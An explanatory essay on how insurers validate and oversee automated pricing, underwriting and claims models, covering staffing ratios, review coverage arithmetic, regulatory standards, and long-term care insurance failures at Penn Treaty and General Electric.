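# What insurance model risk management shows about small teams overseeing automated decisions

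## How insurers automate decisions and who checks them

Model risk management is the practice of finding and limiting the harm that a wrong or misused model can cause. A model here is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, such as a price or the expected cost of a claim. Banks formalized this practice first, and insurers followed from about 2010. Insurers make very large numbers of similar decisions about people they have never met, and computers now make or shape many of these decisions. A few specialists check the models, and a few reviewers look at some of the results.

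Before selling a policy, insurers may use software to set the price, accept or decline the applicant, and assign a risk class, which is a group of customers who have similar expected costs and pay the same rate. Later, they may use it to approve or refuse a claim, estimate a repair bill from photographs of a damaged car, or flag possible fraud. Nearly all of these uses appear in *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, updated in April 2026. Health insurers also automate parts of prior authorization, the step in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it.

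A mistake in any of these decisions costs the customer or the insurer money. If the price is too high, each customer overpays a little and rarely finds out. If it is too low, the insurer loses money on every policy it sells at that price, and may not find out until the claims come in. A wrong risk class misprices one person's policy for as long as it runs, which can be decades for life insurance. A wrongly declined applicant goes without cover or pays more elsewhere. Wrongly refusing a claim is harsher, because the customer has already paid for the cover and is refused when ill or after a fire. A false fraud flag can leave an honest person waiting for money or facing an accusation because of a score.

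Customers complain about refusals, but hardly anyone complains about a premium that is too low or a claim the insurer should not have paid. An insurer that relies on complaints to find its errors will therefore hear mostly about the ones that hurt customers.

### How much runs without a person

In surveys that state regulators published between 2022 and 2025, 88% of auto insurers, 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers said they used AI or machine learning, planned to use it, or planned to explore it. Because these figures include companies that were only considering AI, they don't show how many were using it. They are also hard to compare because the definition of AI changed between surveys. Humphreys (2025), writing as chair of the regulators' survey group, noted in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* that the auto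 and home surveys left out generalized linear models, a long-established family of regression methods that the life and health surveys included.

The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* describes a 2023 survey in which regulators asked life insurers to name each model and state its influence on the decision. "Automation" meant that the model ran without human intervention. "Augmentation" meant that the model suggested an answer and a person decided. "Support" meant that the model supplied information without suggesting an answer.

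| What life insurers used the model for | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or denying applications | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 54 |
| Assigning a risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| Setting pricing assumptions | 5 | 24 | 17 | 1 | 47 |

So insurers kept people close to pricing assumptions, where one choice feeds into a whole line of policies, and mostly let the models run alone on single applicants. That is a reasonable way to spend scarce attention. It also means that the decisions about one named person are the ones least likely to have had a person in them. (These are counts of models, some of them still in research. A model that handled ten applications weighs as much here as one that handled a million.)

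In health insurance, it also matters whether a system approves or denies requests. When a system can only approve, its mistakes cost the insurer money, and a person still makes the refusals. By Humphreys' count, 52 companies reported using AI to approve prior-authorization requests for individual plans, and only 9 reported using it to deny them. For fraud, 38 companies reported tools that refer suspicious claims onward, and 29 reported tools that decide a claim automatically when nothing looks fraudulent. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that nearly two-thirds of 347 European insurers already used generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage.

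An insurer's own checks matter more because a customer who suspects that the data behind a decision are wrong may have nowhere to complain. Most life insurers told the NAIC that they had no process for disputing the data elements in their pricing and underwriting models, except for medical data. Between 42% and 45% of health insurers, depending on the area of the business, let consumers challenge or correct data that US credit-reporting law does not already cover.

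### What counts as a model, and how it goes wrong

Many insurers took their definition of a model from guidance that regulators wrote for banks. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known in the industry as SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to process data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be partly or wholly expert judgment, as long as the output was quantitative. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has since replaced SR 11-7.

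Under a strict reading of that last condition, a rule that rejects every claim filed after a deadline is not a model, because it estimates nothing. A firm could therefore leave it out of its model inventory (the register of models, with their owners, uses and validation results) however many claims it rejected. The Federal Reserve did advise banks to keep rigorous controls on methods outside the definition. PwC's *Model risk management 2.0* (2019) describes many insurers that tailor the SR 11-7 wording, and some that start from a much wider definition, such as any algorithm that the firm uses to make business decisions.

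Model risk is the chance of loss or harm because a model is wrong or misused. Misuse is easy to overlook. For example, a mortality model built on people who took a medical exam may be accurate for them but quite wrong for people who skipped it, and rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

Actuaries need a more specific definition of "wrong" to find a model's faults. *Model Validation for Insurance Enterprise Risk and Capital Models* (Stricker, Wang and Strommen, 2014) distinguishes five kinds of risk. The concept may not suit the purpose, as when a life-insurance model ignores smoking. The implementation may contain a poorly chosen algorithm or a bug. The inputs may be inaccurate or incomplete. The output may be highly sensitive to an input that nobody can estimate well. Finally, the two or three figures that reach management may give the wrong impression, even if the model is sound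 and the technical staff understand it.

The same paper warns insurers against simply adopting banks' models. Insurance models usually forecast much further ahead and often rely on limited data. An insurer may wait many years to learn whether an assumption about deaths or care costs was right, and meanwhile it keeps selling policies priced on that assumption.

### Three layers of checking

The people who build a model and the managers who own it check it first. They write down what it is for, test it, and document their choices. They know the model best but are poorly placed to doubt it. Stricker and colleagues cite research by Panko in which people who had built a spreadsheet alone expected fewer errors than if others had taken part, but spreadsheets built alone appear to contain more errors.

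The second layer is validation, in which people who did not build the model check it before use and at intervals afterwards. At insurers, validators almost always belong to the risk management department, according to PwC. The Federal Reserve wanted validators to have no stake in whether a model passes. It allowed developers to do some of the validation, as long as someone independent reviewed that work critically and did further checks.

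Internal audit is the third layer. Auditors examine whether the whole arrangement works, for example by checking that the inventory is complete and that the validations required by the policy manual took place. They do not normally validate the model again.

Firms often call these layers the "three lines of defense", but the scheme has been less neat in practice than on paper. PwC reported that when insurers first validated their existing models, they often found little or no documentation. Earlier test results were usually missing and may never have existed. The validators ended up helping to write the documentation and redoing the calculation checks, which is the developers' job. This takes up a small team's time and weakens the independence that justified having a second layer. PwC advised validators to point out shortfalls and let others decide how to fix them.

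The arrangement is also fairly new. Among 58 US insurers that PwC surveyed, the first formal program began in 2010. Nearly 60% had one by the end of 2016, and PwC expected more than 85% to have one by 2019. An insurer with a program may still not put every model through it. In the 2025 health survey, 59 companies said they audited their AI models and 25 said they did not, while 64 said they documented validation and 20 said they did not.

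"Effective challenge", the guiding principle of SR 11-7, is meant to make the checking more than paperwork. It means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve tied it to incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the product launch lacks the right incentives. Influence is probably the hardest to see from outside, because an excellent report looks much the same on file whether or not anyone acted on it.

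Validators also have a limited role. They judge whether a model works and gives reliable information, as Stricker and colleagues point out, while management decides whether the firm should build it and rely on it. A validation team can therefore do its job properly even if the company has automated too much.

### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

Validators study how a model behaves over many cases. Other people usually review the individual files. Underwriters reread applications, doctors or nurses look at claims, and investigators follow up fraud flags. When an insurer says that humans oversee its automated decisions, it could mean either group, and the numbers for one group are largely unrelated to those for the other.

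*Models per validator* is the number of models in the inventory divided by the number of staff who manage and check them, counted as full-time equivalents (two half-time people make one). An insurer with 200 models and eight such staff has 25 models per validator. The ratio measures how thinly the firm spreads its experts, but not how many customers the models affect, because one of the 200 may price a million policies and another may run once a year for a board paper.

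*Reviewer load* is the number of individual decisions that one person must check in a given time, for example 24 files a day.

*Coverage* is the share of automated decisions that a person examines. It follows from the staffing and the pace of work over any chosen period:

**coverage = (reviewers × working minutes per reviewer ÷ minutes per case) ÷ decisions**

Suppose an insurer makes 10,000 automated decisions a day and employs five reviewers, who each spend six hours a day checking cases at 15 minutes per case. Each reviewer can check 24 cases a day, so the team can check 120, or 1.2% of the decisions. Checking every decision at the same pace would require about 417 reviewers.

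An insurer can also raise coverage by spending less time on each case. The same five people can review 18% of cases at one minute each, or 100% at just under 11 seconds each. At that speed the insurer can truthfully state that a person reviewed every decision, so a coverage figure means little without the time spent per case.

Reviewing a small share of decisions is more useful for measuring a model's error rate than for correcting individual errors. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 daily decisions are wrong, that the five reviewers draw their 120 cases at random, and, optimistically, that they recognize every error they see. On an average day they will find two or three of the 200 wrong decisions, and the rest will go uncorrected. After 20 working days, they will have read 2,400 files and found about 48 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at 2%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. If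 the insurer then repairs the model, everyone whose case is decided later benefits. But a fault that affects one decision a day will appear in the sample only about once in 83 working days, and reviewers may well mistake it for a fluke.

All this assumes that the insurer knows which decisions its models made. In the 2023 life survey, 55 of 94 companies told regulators they did not track policies issued with AI separately from fully underwritten ones. Tracking is probably more common than this suggests. NAIC staff thought that companies probably tracked these policies manually, and only about 50 of the 94 answered the detailed underwriting questions, so some of the others may have had nothing to track. Still, a company that cannot separate the two groups cannot calculate what share of its AI-issued policies it checks or compare the two groups' outcomes.

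Oversight works when people find errors, measure them, and correct them before they do large harm. None of the three ratios measures this. Any of these steps can fail on its own. Reviewers may notice odd cases for years without anyone counting them, or a validator may measure an error precisely but lack the influence to get it fixed. Whether a harm is large is a matter of judgment and depends on who bears it. An error too small to appear in an insurer's accounts can still leave one patient with a ruinous hospital bill.

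## How many models each validator covers at European insurers

Validating one model can take a specialist several weeks, so the number of models per validator largely determines how often each model gets a thorough check. The few published figures on this ratio come from consultancies and industry bodies.

### What a validator does

A validator reviewing a hypothetical model that predicts the yearly cost of water damage for each insured home starts by finding out what the model is for and who uses the results. Stricker and colleagues treat vague documentation on this point as a warning sign, because nobody can judge a method without knowing which decision it supports. They also want evidence that the builders chose which risks to include before they chose the mathematics. A team that starts from a favorite method may leave out whatever that method handles badly, such as the age of the pipes.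 If the basic concept fails, testing the rest of the model is pointless.

The validator then checks the data by comparing totals with the claims ledger, looking for missing or duplicated records, and confirming that the codes mean what the builders think they mean. Stricker and colleagues warn that codes in source systems sometimes change without notice to the modelers. If code 3 used to mean "burst pipe" and now means "storm", the model will count storms as burst pipes. The validator also asks what evidence supports each assumption, including those about future repair costs.

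The validator tests the calculation by independently rebuilding part of it. Suppose the documented formula starts at €80, multiplies by 1.5 for old pipes, and multiplies by 0.75 for a ground-floor flat, giving €90. If the model returns €120, somebody probably left out the ground-floor factor.

Checking all the code this way often takes too long to be realistic, and Stricker and colleagues do not ask for it. Instead, they mostly suggest checking how the developers worked. Validators check whether the developers kept old versions, whether automated tests run at regular intervals or after every change, and whether people who know the business chose the test cases and included inputs that the software should reject. Only a fraction of these checks deal with the model's content, as Stricker and colleagues acknowledge, so a validator who relies on them could easily miss a mistake made by even careful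 developers.

Comparing predictions with outcomes, or back-testing, is more direct but needs a lot of data. Suppose the model predicts 200 claims averaging €4,500 across 10,000 homes, or €900,000 in total, and the actual bill is €1,080,000. The 20% excess might be bad luck. If claims occur independently and the standard deviation of their size equals the average, the standard deviation of the total is

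**€4,500 × √(2 × 200) = €90,000**

The 20% excess is two standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in roughly one year out of 40, so the validator has good reason to suspect the model. With only 1,000 homes, the same excess would be about 0.6 standard deviations and would be almost no evidence against the model.

Back-testing works even less well for rare disasters. Stricker and colleagues suggest feeding a past year's actual investment returns and large losses into the model to see whether it reproduces that year's profit. If it does, the model's mechanics are probably right, but the validator has learned nothing about how likely extreme losses are. In long-term care insurance, the claims needed to test today's price may be decades away.

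The validator therefore also tests how much the model's output depends on uncertain inputs. A sensitivity test changes one input at a time. If an extra percentage point of repair-cost inflation raises the premium by 1%, a rough estimate of inflation is enough, but if it raises the premium by 15%, the insurer needs much better evidence. A stress test combines changes to represent a bad event, such as a hard frost that bursts pipes across a region. A reverse stress test starts from the company's failure and works back to the events most likely to cause it.

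Finally, the validator writes up the findings, and someone has to fix the problems and confirm that the fixes worked. LCP, a consultancy that sells validation services, surveyed insurers for its *Market Insights Report* (2025). In the survey, 63% named reporting as one of the most resource-intensive parts of validating their capital models, ahead of sensitivity testing at 41%. Tight timescales and a lack of resources were the most common difficulties, each cited by 59%. One respondent pointed out that validation comes last, so every earlier delay cuts into the validators' time.

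### What Solvency II and ASOP 56 ask for

Solvency II is the EU's law on how much capital insurers must hold against losses. An insurer can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own internal model. Article 124, which appears in EIOPA's *Validation standards*, requires an insurer with an internal model to validate it regularly. The insurer must monitor the model's performance, test its results against experience, check the data, and find out how sensitive the results are to key assumptions.

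EIOPA's *Validation tools* requires an insurer to test its model's results and key assumptions against experience at least once a year, both for single outputs and for totals, and to identify the reason for any significant divergence. The insurer must also carry out a reverse stress test. EIOPA's *Model validation process* requires validators to be free from influence by those who develop or run the model. It also requires the insurer to decide how often to validate each part, who is responsible for each task, and what to do when validators find a problem. UK insurers have much the same basic duties under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Validation Standards*.

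These rules do not set a minimum number of validators or a maximum number of models per validator. They cover only internal capital models, so they do not apply to a model used to price home insurance or refuse claims unless it is part of the capital calculation.

The rules also don't require insurers to have a separate validation department. In the LCP survey, where firms could name several arrangements, 63% used the wider capital team for validation and 33% had a dedicated internal team. At the larger firms, the first line, which builds and uses the models, did about 56% of the validation work. Someone from the capital team can still be independent of a particular model, but it is probably awkward for them to fail a close colleague's work.

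US actuaries follow a professional standard that covers many more models but requires less independence. Since October 2020, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, or ASOP 56, has applied to pricing, reserving, predictive and other models whenever an actuary judges that relying on the output has a material effect for the user. The actuary should understand the model's purpose and known weaknesses, test it sufficiently, and confirm that the output reasonably represents what it is supposed to represent. An actuary who relies on someone else's model without being able to see fully how it works should disclose the extent of that reliance.

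The wording is much weaker on review by another qualified professional, which the actuary "may consider" depending on the model's nature and complexity. Actuaries who check their own output can therefore comply, although this would not count as independent validation. The Actuarial Standards Board also lets them weigh the cost of precautions against the reduction in risk. The standard binds actuaries, not companies, so it may not cover a claims model that data scientists built and run without an actuary.

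### Deeper checks for riskier models

Few teams could carry out every step for every model each year, so firms sort models into tiers by risk and check the riskier ones more thoroughly and more often. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* lists the usual criteria as financial impact, importance to regulators, and the complexity of the method.

Validating lower-risk models less often and in less depth can greatly reduce the work. Suppose an insurer has 100 models and a full validation takes 40 working days. Fully validating every model each year would take 4,000 days, or about 18 people working 220 days each. If the insurer fully validated only its 20 high-risk models each year, that would take 800 days. Reviewing 30 medium-risk models every three years, at 20 days each, would add an average of 200 days a year. Reviewing the other 50 every five years, at 10 days each,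 would add 100. The total would be 1,100 days a year, which five people could manage.

But a model in the wrong tier may go unexamined for years. An insurer could sensibly rate a claims model as low-risk while testing it on a few hundred cases, then extend it to all claims and forget to change the rating. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, a bank may limit its oversight of an immaterial model to listing and monitoring it, but should watch for conditions that would make the model material. McKinsey warns that giving a model a single tier can understate the risk when a company uses it for several purposes, and recommends rating each use separately.

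Firms can also be too cautious. The Risk.net article *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say* reports that banks complain of spending scarce resources on validating models of limited importance. Insurers seem to do something similar within their capital models. In the LCP survey, 31% of respondents said that validating market risk took a lot of time, though market risk typically contributes less than 10% of the capital requirement.

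### Models and staff in Deloitte's surveys

For *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025), Deloitte surveyed 49 insurers in Europe and South Africa between July and September 2025, asking how many models they had in their inventories and how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) they dedicated to model risk management. Dividing the average number of models by the average number of FTEs gives roughly 2 models per FTE at small insurers, 12 at medium ones and 11 at large ones. The previous edition, *Preparing for a growing model landscape in a fast-changing world* (2023), covered 34 insurers, and its figures give very different ratios.

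| Size of insurer (balance sheet) | Models, 2025 | FTEs, 2025 | Models per FTE, 2025 | Models, 2023 | Models per FTE, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under €30 billion) | 18 | 8 | 2 | 39 | 7–10 |
| Medium (€30–100 billion) | 108 | 9 | 12 | 206 | 34–52 |
| Large (over €100 billion) | 188 | 17 | 11 | 240 | 40–60 |

(The 2023 ratios are ranges because Deloitte described staffing that year as 4 to 6 FTEs on average.)

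At 12 models per FTE, each model gets about 18 working days of staff time a year. That time has to cover validation as well as keeping the inventory, writing policies and reporting to the board. At 50 models per FTE, each model would get little more than four days.

A change in who answered the survey probably explains why the reported ratio at medium and large insurers fell by two-thirds or more in two years. For a real fall of that size, they would have had to hire a great many people, remove half the models from their lists, or do some of both. Deloitte also removed outliers from the 2023 staffing figures but mentions no such step for 2025, and a few unusually large teams can raise an average considerably. Such teams might explain why small insurers appear to have eight full-time staff for 18 models, even though more than half of them told Deloitte that they used no tool to manage model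 risk, not even Excel.

The 2025 ratios are rough for other reasons too. They are averages divided by averages, so they may not describe any actual company. If one insurer has 20 models and 10 staff, and another has 180 models and 5 staff, this method gives 13 models per person, when the true figures are 2 and 36. Inventories also vary widely. Among medium-sized insurers, the quarter with the fewest models had at most 24, and the quarter with the most had over 120.

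Only about half of the insurers had a model inventory. The model counts presumably come from these companies, while the others could still report staff, so the average numbers of models and staff may describe different groups of insurers. Of the insurers with an inventory, only 42% considered it at least 75% complete. If a medium-sized insurer lists 108 models but has overlooked 40% of those it uses, the real total is 180, and nine staff would have 20 models each. Insurers also define models differently. Only 59% had a company-wide definition, and about half of these had written their own.

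The staff figures include everyone dedicated to model risk management, some of whom may never validate anything, so the number of models per validator is probably higher. Deloitte advises companies on model risk management, so it benefits if readers conclude that they need to do more of it. This probably did not affect the count of models, but it could have influenced which shortcomings the report emphasizes. Respondents may have had the opposite incentive, since 43% were chief risk officers describing arrangements they were probably responsible for.

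About 28 of the 49 insurers used AI or machine learning models. Only 15% of these, or roughly four companies, considered their framework fully adequate to govern such models, while another 77% considered it adequate to some extent. The share that had created additional procedures for these models rose from 40% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, but the share that considered their framework fully adequate did not rise (it was 19% in 2023, a difference too small to be meaningful in samples this size). Only 46% of the companies using AI included it in their model risk framework.

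### What the bank surveys add

Banks tend to have more models. In Deloitte's bank edition of the same report (2025), which covers 87 banks, the averages were 58 models at small banks, 132 at medium ones and 365 at large ones, after Deloitte excluded the largest outliers. One bank had 3,774. Deloitte published the number of validation staff only in bands, so a comparable figure for models per validator can't be calculated. Among small banks, 93% had ten or fewer validation staff, and 84% of large banks had fewer than 100. The banks validated 39% of their models every year and 35% every two or three years. They validated the remaining 27% or so every five years, only once, or never.

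The Risk Management Association (2024), an industry body, ran a similar survey of 100 risk leaders, mostly at North American banks. Banks with over $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 validators and wanted 18 more. The average inventory was 175 models, but that figure covers banks of all sizes, so it can't be divided by 115 to get the number of models per validator.

*The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023) uses a different measure, the number of model developers for each validator. The median was two among 53 firms that answered in late 2022. This may be the more informative ratio, because a few validators have to understand whatever the developers produce. Stricker and colleagues noted in 2014 that most validation teams were small compared with the modeling teams and struggled to match all their skills.

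The workload seems to be growing. McKinsey found that the number of validations European banks did each year had risen by more than 10%, and about 80% of the banks expected more models to need validation over the next year. In a survey by ProSight (2026), the association formed when RMA merged with another industry body, banks of all sizes reported having too few staff. Department heads rarely report having too many staff, so this is weak evidence that the teams were failing at their work.

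### Why the ratio does not reflect the number of decisions

The number of models per validator stays the same when an insurer extends a claims model from 10,000 cases a year to a million. Much of the validators' work also stays the same, because rebuilding a formula takes as long for a million cases as for 10,000. This makes validation efficient, but if the model gets 1% of cases wrong, the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 10,000 a year.

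Insurers leave many of the models that decide individual cases out of the count. Deloitte asked insurers which types of model their model risk frameworks covered. Among insurers that used each type, 87% included insurance-risk models for capital calculations, 70% included pricing and underwriting models, half included claims and expense models, and a fifth included models for fraud, money laundering and identity checks. Capital models don't make decisions about individual customers. An insurer could therefore have only two models per validator and still have no validator checking the software that flags its customers for fraud.

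### Whether larger teams find more errors

None of these surveys relates the size of a validation team to the number of errors it finds. But almost 90% of the banks in RMA's 2024 survey had found issues through their regular model reviews, which are lighter than full validations. Most said this happened less than half the time.

According to the Risk.net article *Model citizens*, the European Central Bank visited 30 banks and found an average of 32 issues with modeling practices at each, nine of them severe. The banks' own validators should have examined many of these models already. Either they had missed the problems or nobody had fixed them, and more validators would help mainly if the problems had been missed.

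The closest thing to evidence on the number of validators comes from software development. Software companies sometimes count how many independent people have created and tested each section of a program, and Stricker and colleagues report that this gives some insight into whether the program is correct. This is a reason to have someone other than the author check a model, but it doesn't show whether a team of twelve would find more errors than a team of nine.

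A validator who reports 30 problems may be unusually good or may have been given an unusually bad model, so an insurer could learn more from having two people validate the same model separately than from counting findings. If one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 faults appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about four undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for anyone to see.

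It is also unclear how far software can substitute for additional staff. In Deloitte's bank survey, 48% said automating parts of validation had not changed its accuracy, while 21% reported a significant improvement.

Even a team that finds every fault needs the power to stop the model. In the ProSight survey, 40% of respondents said their institution would pause a model after a severe enough review finding. The others would apparently keep using it while someone worked on a fix.

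## Long-term care insurance and an assumption that reviews did not correct in time

Long-term care insurance pays for help with daily tasks such as washing, dressing and eating when people can no longer manage alone, whether at home, in assisted living or in a nursing home. Americans often buy a policy in their fifties and claim, if they ever do, in their eighties. Until the early 2000s, US insurers sold many of these policies far too cheaply, partly because they greatly overestimated how many customers would drop their coverage. Actuaries, auditors and state regulators reviewed the figures year after year, but the largest corrections came when the customers were already old.

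### Why the price depends on people who quit

Customers pay a level premium, which is more than their care costs in the early years, and the insurer invests the difference for later. The insurer can't cancel the policy or charge one person more for getting older or sicker, but it can raise the premium for everyone in a state who holds the same policy if the state regulator agrees.

A customer who stops paying premiums lets the policy lapse and generally gets nothing back. The premiums already paid help fund care for customers who stay, so an insurer that expects many lapses can charge everyone less.

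Suppose 1,000 people buy a policy, none of them die, and those who still hold it after 20 years cost the insurer an average of $50,000 each. If 5% of the remaining customers lapse every year, 36% are left after 20 years (0.95²⁰). If only 1% lapse, 82% are left (0.99²⁰), and the insurer has 2.3 times as many people to pay for. It also collects premiums for longer, but this brings in only 42% more. Ignoring interest, the break-even premium is the total cost of claims divided by the number of yearly premiums:

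**5% lapses: 358 × $50,000 ÷ 12,830 = about $1,400 a year**

**1% lapses: 818 × $50,000 ÷ 18,209 = about $2,250 a year**

An insurer that expected 5% and got 1% should have charged about 60% more from the start. The later it notices, the fewer premiums it has left to recover the shortfall.

| When the insurer corrects the price | Yearly premium needed from then on | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2,250 | 60% |
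| After 10 years | $3,180 | 130% |
| After 15 years | $5,060 | 260% |

(The lapse rates are round numbers for illustration, not any company's. The table also assumes that nobody quits because of the increase. In practice healthy customers are the likeliest to leave, which raises the average cost of those who remain.)

### Lapses, interest rates and longer claims

At Penn Treaty, a Pennsylvania insurer that sold little besides long-term care insurance, fewer customers than expected dropped the policies they had bought before 2002. Judge Leavitt (2012), in *Consedine v. Penn Treaty Network America Insurance*, thought this was probably because customers couldn't find similar cover elsewhere at such a low price, even after premium increases. The price was already inadequate, and the unexpectedly low number of lapses made it more so.

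Other insurers had the same experience. LIMRA, an industry research body, reported in *More Consumers Are Hanging On to Their Long-Term Care Insurance Policies* (2015) that lapse and death rates among long-term care policyholders remained low. Its data for 2008 to 2011 showed that people with unlimited benefits, who could cost insurers the most, lapsed less often than people with limited benefits.

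Interest rates then fell. In April 2009, Milliman, Penn Treaty's consulting actuaries, assumed that newly invested money would earn 7.54% a year. By July 2010, Milliman had cut the assumed rate to 5.74%. Over 20 years, a dollar grows to $4.28 at the first rate and $3.05 at the second. In Milliman's projections, the changes to this one assumption cost Penn Treaty and its subsidiary $320 million.

Claims also became more common and lasted longer. In many areas, home care and assisted living had been scarce or had very long waits, so policyholders often didn't claim. According to Leavitt, as these services spread in the 1990s and 2000s, claims rose further than any long-term care insurer had anticipated. Penn Treaty added to its own trouble because, until 2001, it mostly sold policies with looser conditions for claiming, while much of the industry was moving to stricter ones. One policy form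 it sold between 1996 and 2001 accounted for 27% of the benefits it paid in 2009.

### Thin data that everyone shared

Most of the money was expected to go to people at ages, or after periods of cover, for which there was little data. In Milliman's 2010 projection for Penn Treaty, people who had held their policies for more than 16 years accounted for 71% of the present value of future claims. People over 90 accounted for 29%. Milliman did not consider the data on either group fully credible.

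As a rule of thumb, actuaries give a group's own data full weight only if it has at least 1,082 claims. With that many, chance alone will move the count by more than 5% only about one time in ten. Edward Mohoric, who directed Milliman's projections, treated 13 to 15 claims as credible. With 14 claims, the equivalent margin is about 44%.

Lapses are hard to measure too, because an insurer may not know whether a customer who stopped paying had dropped the policy or died. Schmitz, Dalton and colleagues describe one method in *Long-term care first principles modeling*. Actuaries count all the healthy customers' policies that ended and subtract an assumed number of deaths. If 300 policies ended and the actuary assumes 150 deaths, the other 150 count as lapses. But if 230 of those customers had actually died, only 70 policies had lapsed.

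Insurers filled the gaps with one another's experience. Penn Treaty's original pricing was broadly in line with the industry's assumptions. Milliman combined data from its long-term care clients into guidelines, which it used as a starting point when pricing products for companies with no experience of their own. Pooling is sensible when data are scarce, but it makes comparing a company's assumptions with its competitors' a weaker check, because they may all share the same mistake. Pooled studies were also slow. LIMRA and the Society of Actuaries (2021) combined lapse data from 18 companies, but the data ended in 2016.

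Slow feedback is a better excuse for the claims error than for the lapse error, because customers start lapsing in the first year. If an insurer with 10,000 policies expected 5% of them, or 500, to lapse and only 100 did, chance would not explain the difference. A few years of data can't establish how people will behave after 15 years, but they would be a good reason to reconsider the price for new customers.

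### Penn Treaty's reviewers disagreed by more than a billion dollars

In 2001 Penn Treaty found that claims were running above expectations, added $125 million to its reserves (the money set aside for future claims), and began asking states for higher premiums. It soon stopped selling policies for six months while it repaired its finances. States approved a shrinking share of the increases it requested.

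| Year of request | Average increase requested | Share of the requested increases approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 92% |
| 2003 | 16% | 80% |
| 2005 | 23% | 66% |
| 2006 | 37% | 54% |

Leavitt considered these requests actuarially justified and blamed politics for the refusals. State regulators were supposed to check the price, but they were under pressure to keep it low. Arthur Lucker, an actuary who examined such requests for several states, estimated that he reviewed more than 250 in three years, or about one every two or three working days. He typically made his own projections and suggested a suitable increase, but he did not recommend whether to approve the request.

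The Pennsylvania insurance commissioner took over Penn Treaty in January 2009, with the company's consent, and kept Milliman as its actuaries. Between April 2009 and July 2010, Milliman raised its estimate of future claims from $2.6 billion to $4.1 billion. Leavitt found that most of this rise came from Milliman changing its view of its earlier work, not from new claims data. For example, Milliman had assumed that older people's improving health would reduce claims by 2.5% a year. In one scenario, Milliman roughly halved that rate by taking a square root (the square root of 1.025 is about 1.012). None of the three main actuarial witnesses had seen this done before.

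Karl Volkmar, the actuary for Penn Treaty's owners, used the company's claims records and Milliman's software to estimate future claims at $2.7 billion to $2.9 billion.

The commissioner had also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to look at Milliman's methods. A principal at the firm told the team that "we cannot opine on the reasonableness of anything, including the weather". Its report described what Milliman had done without judging it, so the outside review did not help anyone tell whether the work was right.

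Leavitt rejected Milliman's estimate of the deficit and in May 2012 refused to let the commissioner liquidate the companies. The state tried again in 2016, and the court ordered liquidation on March 1, 2017, according to *Penn Treaty Network America Insurance Company*, a page by NOLHGA, the national association of state guaranty funds. By then the company had $500 million in assets against projected claims of $4.6 billion, InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Judge OKs liquidation of Lehigh Valley insurance company, Penn Treaty American*. About 76,000 policyholders had to rely on the guaranty funds, which cover failed insurers' customers, generally up to a cap. In South Dakota, for example, the cap was $100,000.

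The Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *PA Insurance Commissioner Announces Court Approval of Liquidation of Penn Treaty* states that a rescue would have required further premium increases averaging more than 300%. Milliman's pessimism therefore looks closer to the truth than Volkmar's estimate, but the comparison is inconclusive, partly because the $4.6 billion was itself a projection. The commissioner's staff had also stopped filing for new increases in 2009, which both sides agreed cost the companies hundreds of millions of dollars.

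### General Electric passed its test every year

General Electric (GE) had left most of its insurance business by 2006 but still reinsured about 300,000 long-term care policies, taking on some or all of the risk from the companies that sold them. Each year it tested whether its reserves and future premiums would cover future claims across all its insurance. GE (2018) told investors that it passed every year through 2016. Under US accounting rules, a pass meant that the original assumptions stayed locked. Its auditor, KPMG, also tested the result every year.

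A test of the total margin can hide a worsening assumption. If GE started with a comfortable margin, claims could exceed the forecast for years before the total turned negative, and profits on one group of policies could offset losses on another. GE had also been adjusting its old claims forecasts in small steps. When it rebuilt them in 2017 with two outside actuarial firms, it took a pre-tax charge of $9.5 billion and expected to put about $15 billion into its insurance subsidiaries over seven years.

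GE explained that it had only recently obtained enough data on older customers. In one group of policies, about 40% of all claims so far at ages 80 and over had occurred in the previous two years. On the same call, an analyst asked whether GE had considered other auditors, since KPMG had reviewed the figures every year. GE's chief executive replied that the yearly testing had followed industry practice. That was probably true, but it offered little reassurance about the testing. Another analyst found it hard to imagine that a $15 billion problem had appeared within a year.

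The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that people inside GE had seen the problem earlier. According to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2020), which describes the SEC's order, claims came in above expectations in 2015, and managers at the insurance subsidiary assumed that unspecified medical advances would reduce future claims. Claims worsened again in 2016 and an actuary questioned whether the assumptions were supportable, but the subsidiary did not follow up. The test that August would have produced a $178 million charge. Executives then switched to a method that projected end-2015 data forward and left out the claims data received in 2016, which turned the result into an $86 million surplus. Internal auditors questioned the change.

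GE agreed to pay $200 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *General Electric Agrees to Pay $200 Million Penalty for Disclosure Violations* (2020). The penalty also covered disclosures about GE's power business, and the SEC did not allege that GE had misstated its accounts. The order still shows why an insurer may be slow to admit this kind of error. The insurer must record the loss from decades of future claims all at once, and the managers who must report it are often the ones who missed it.

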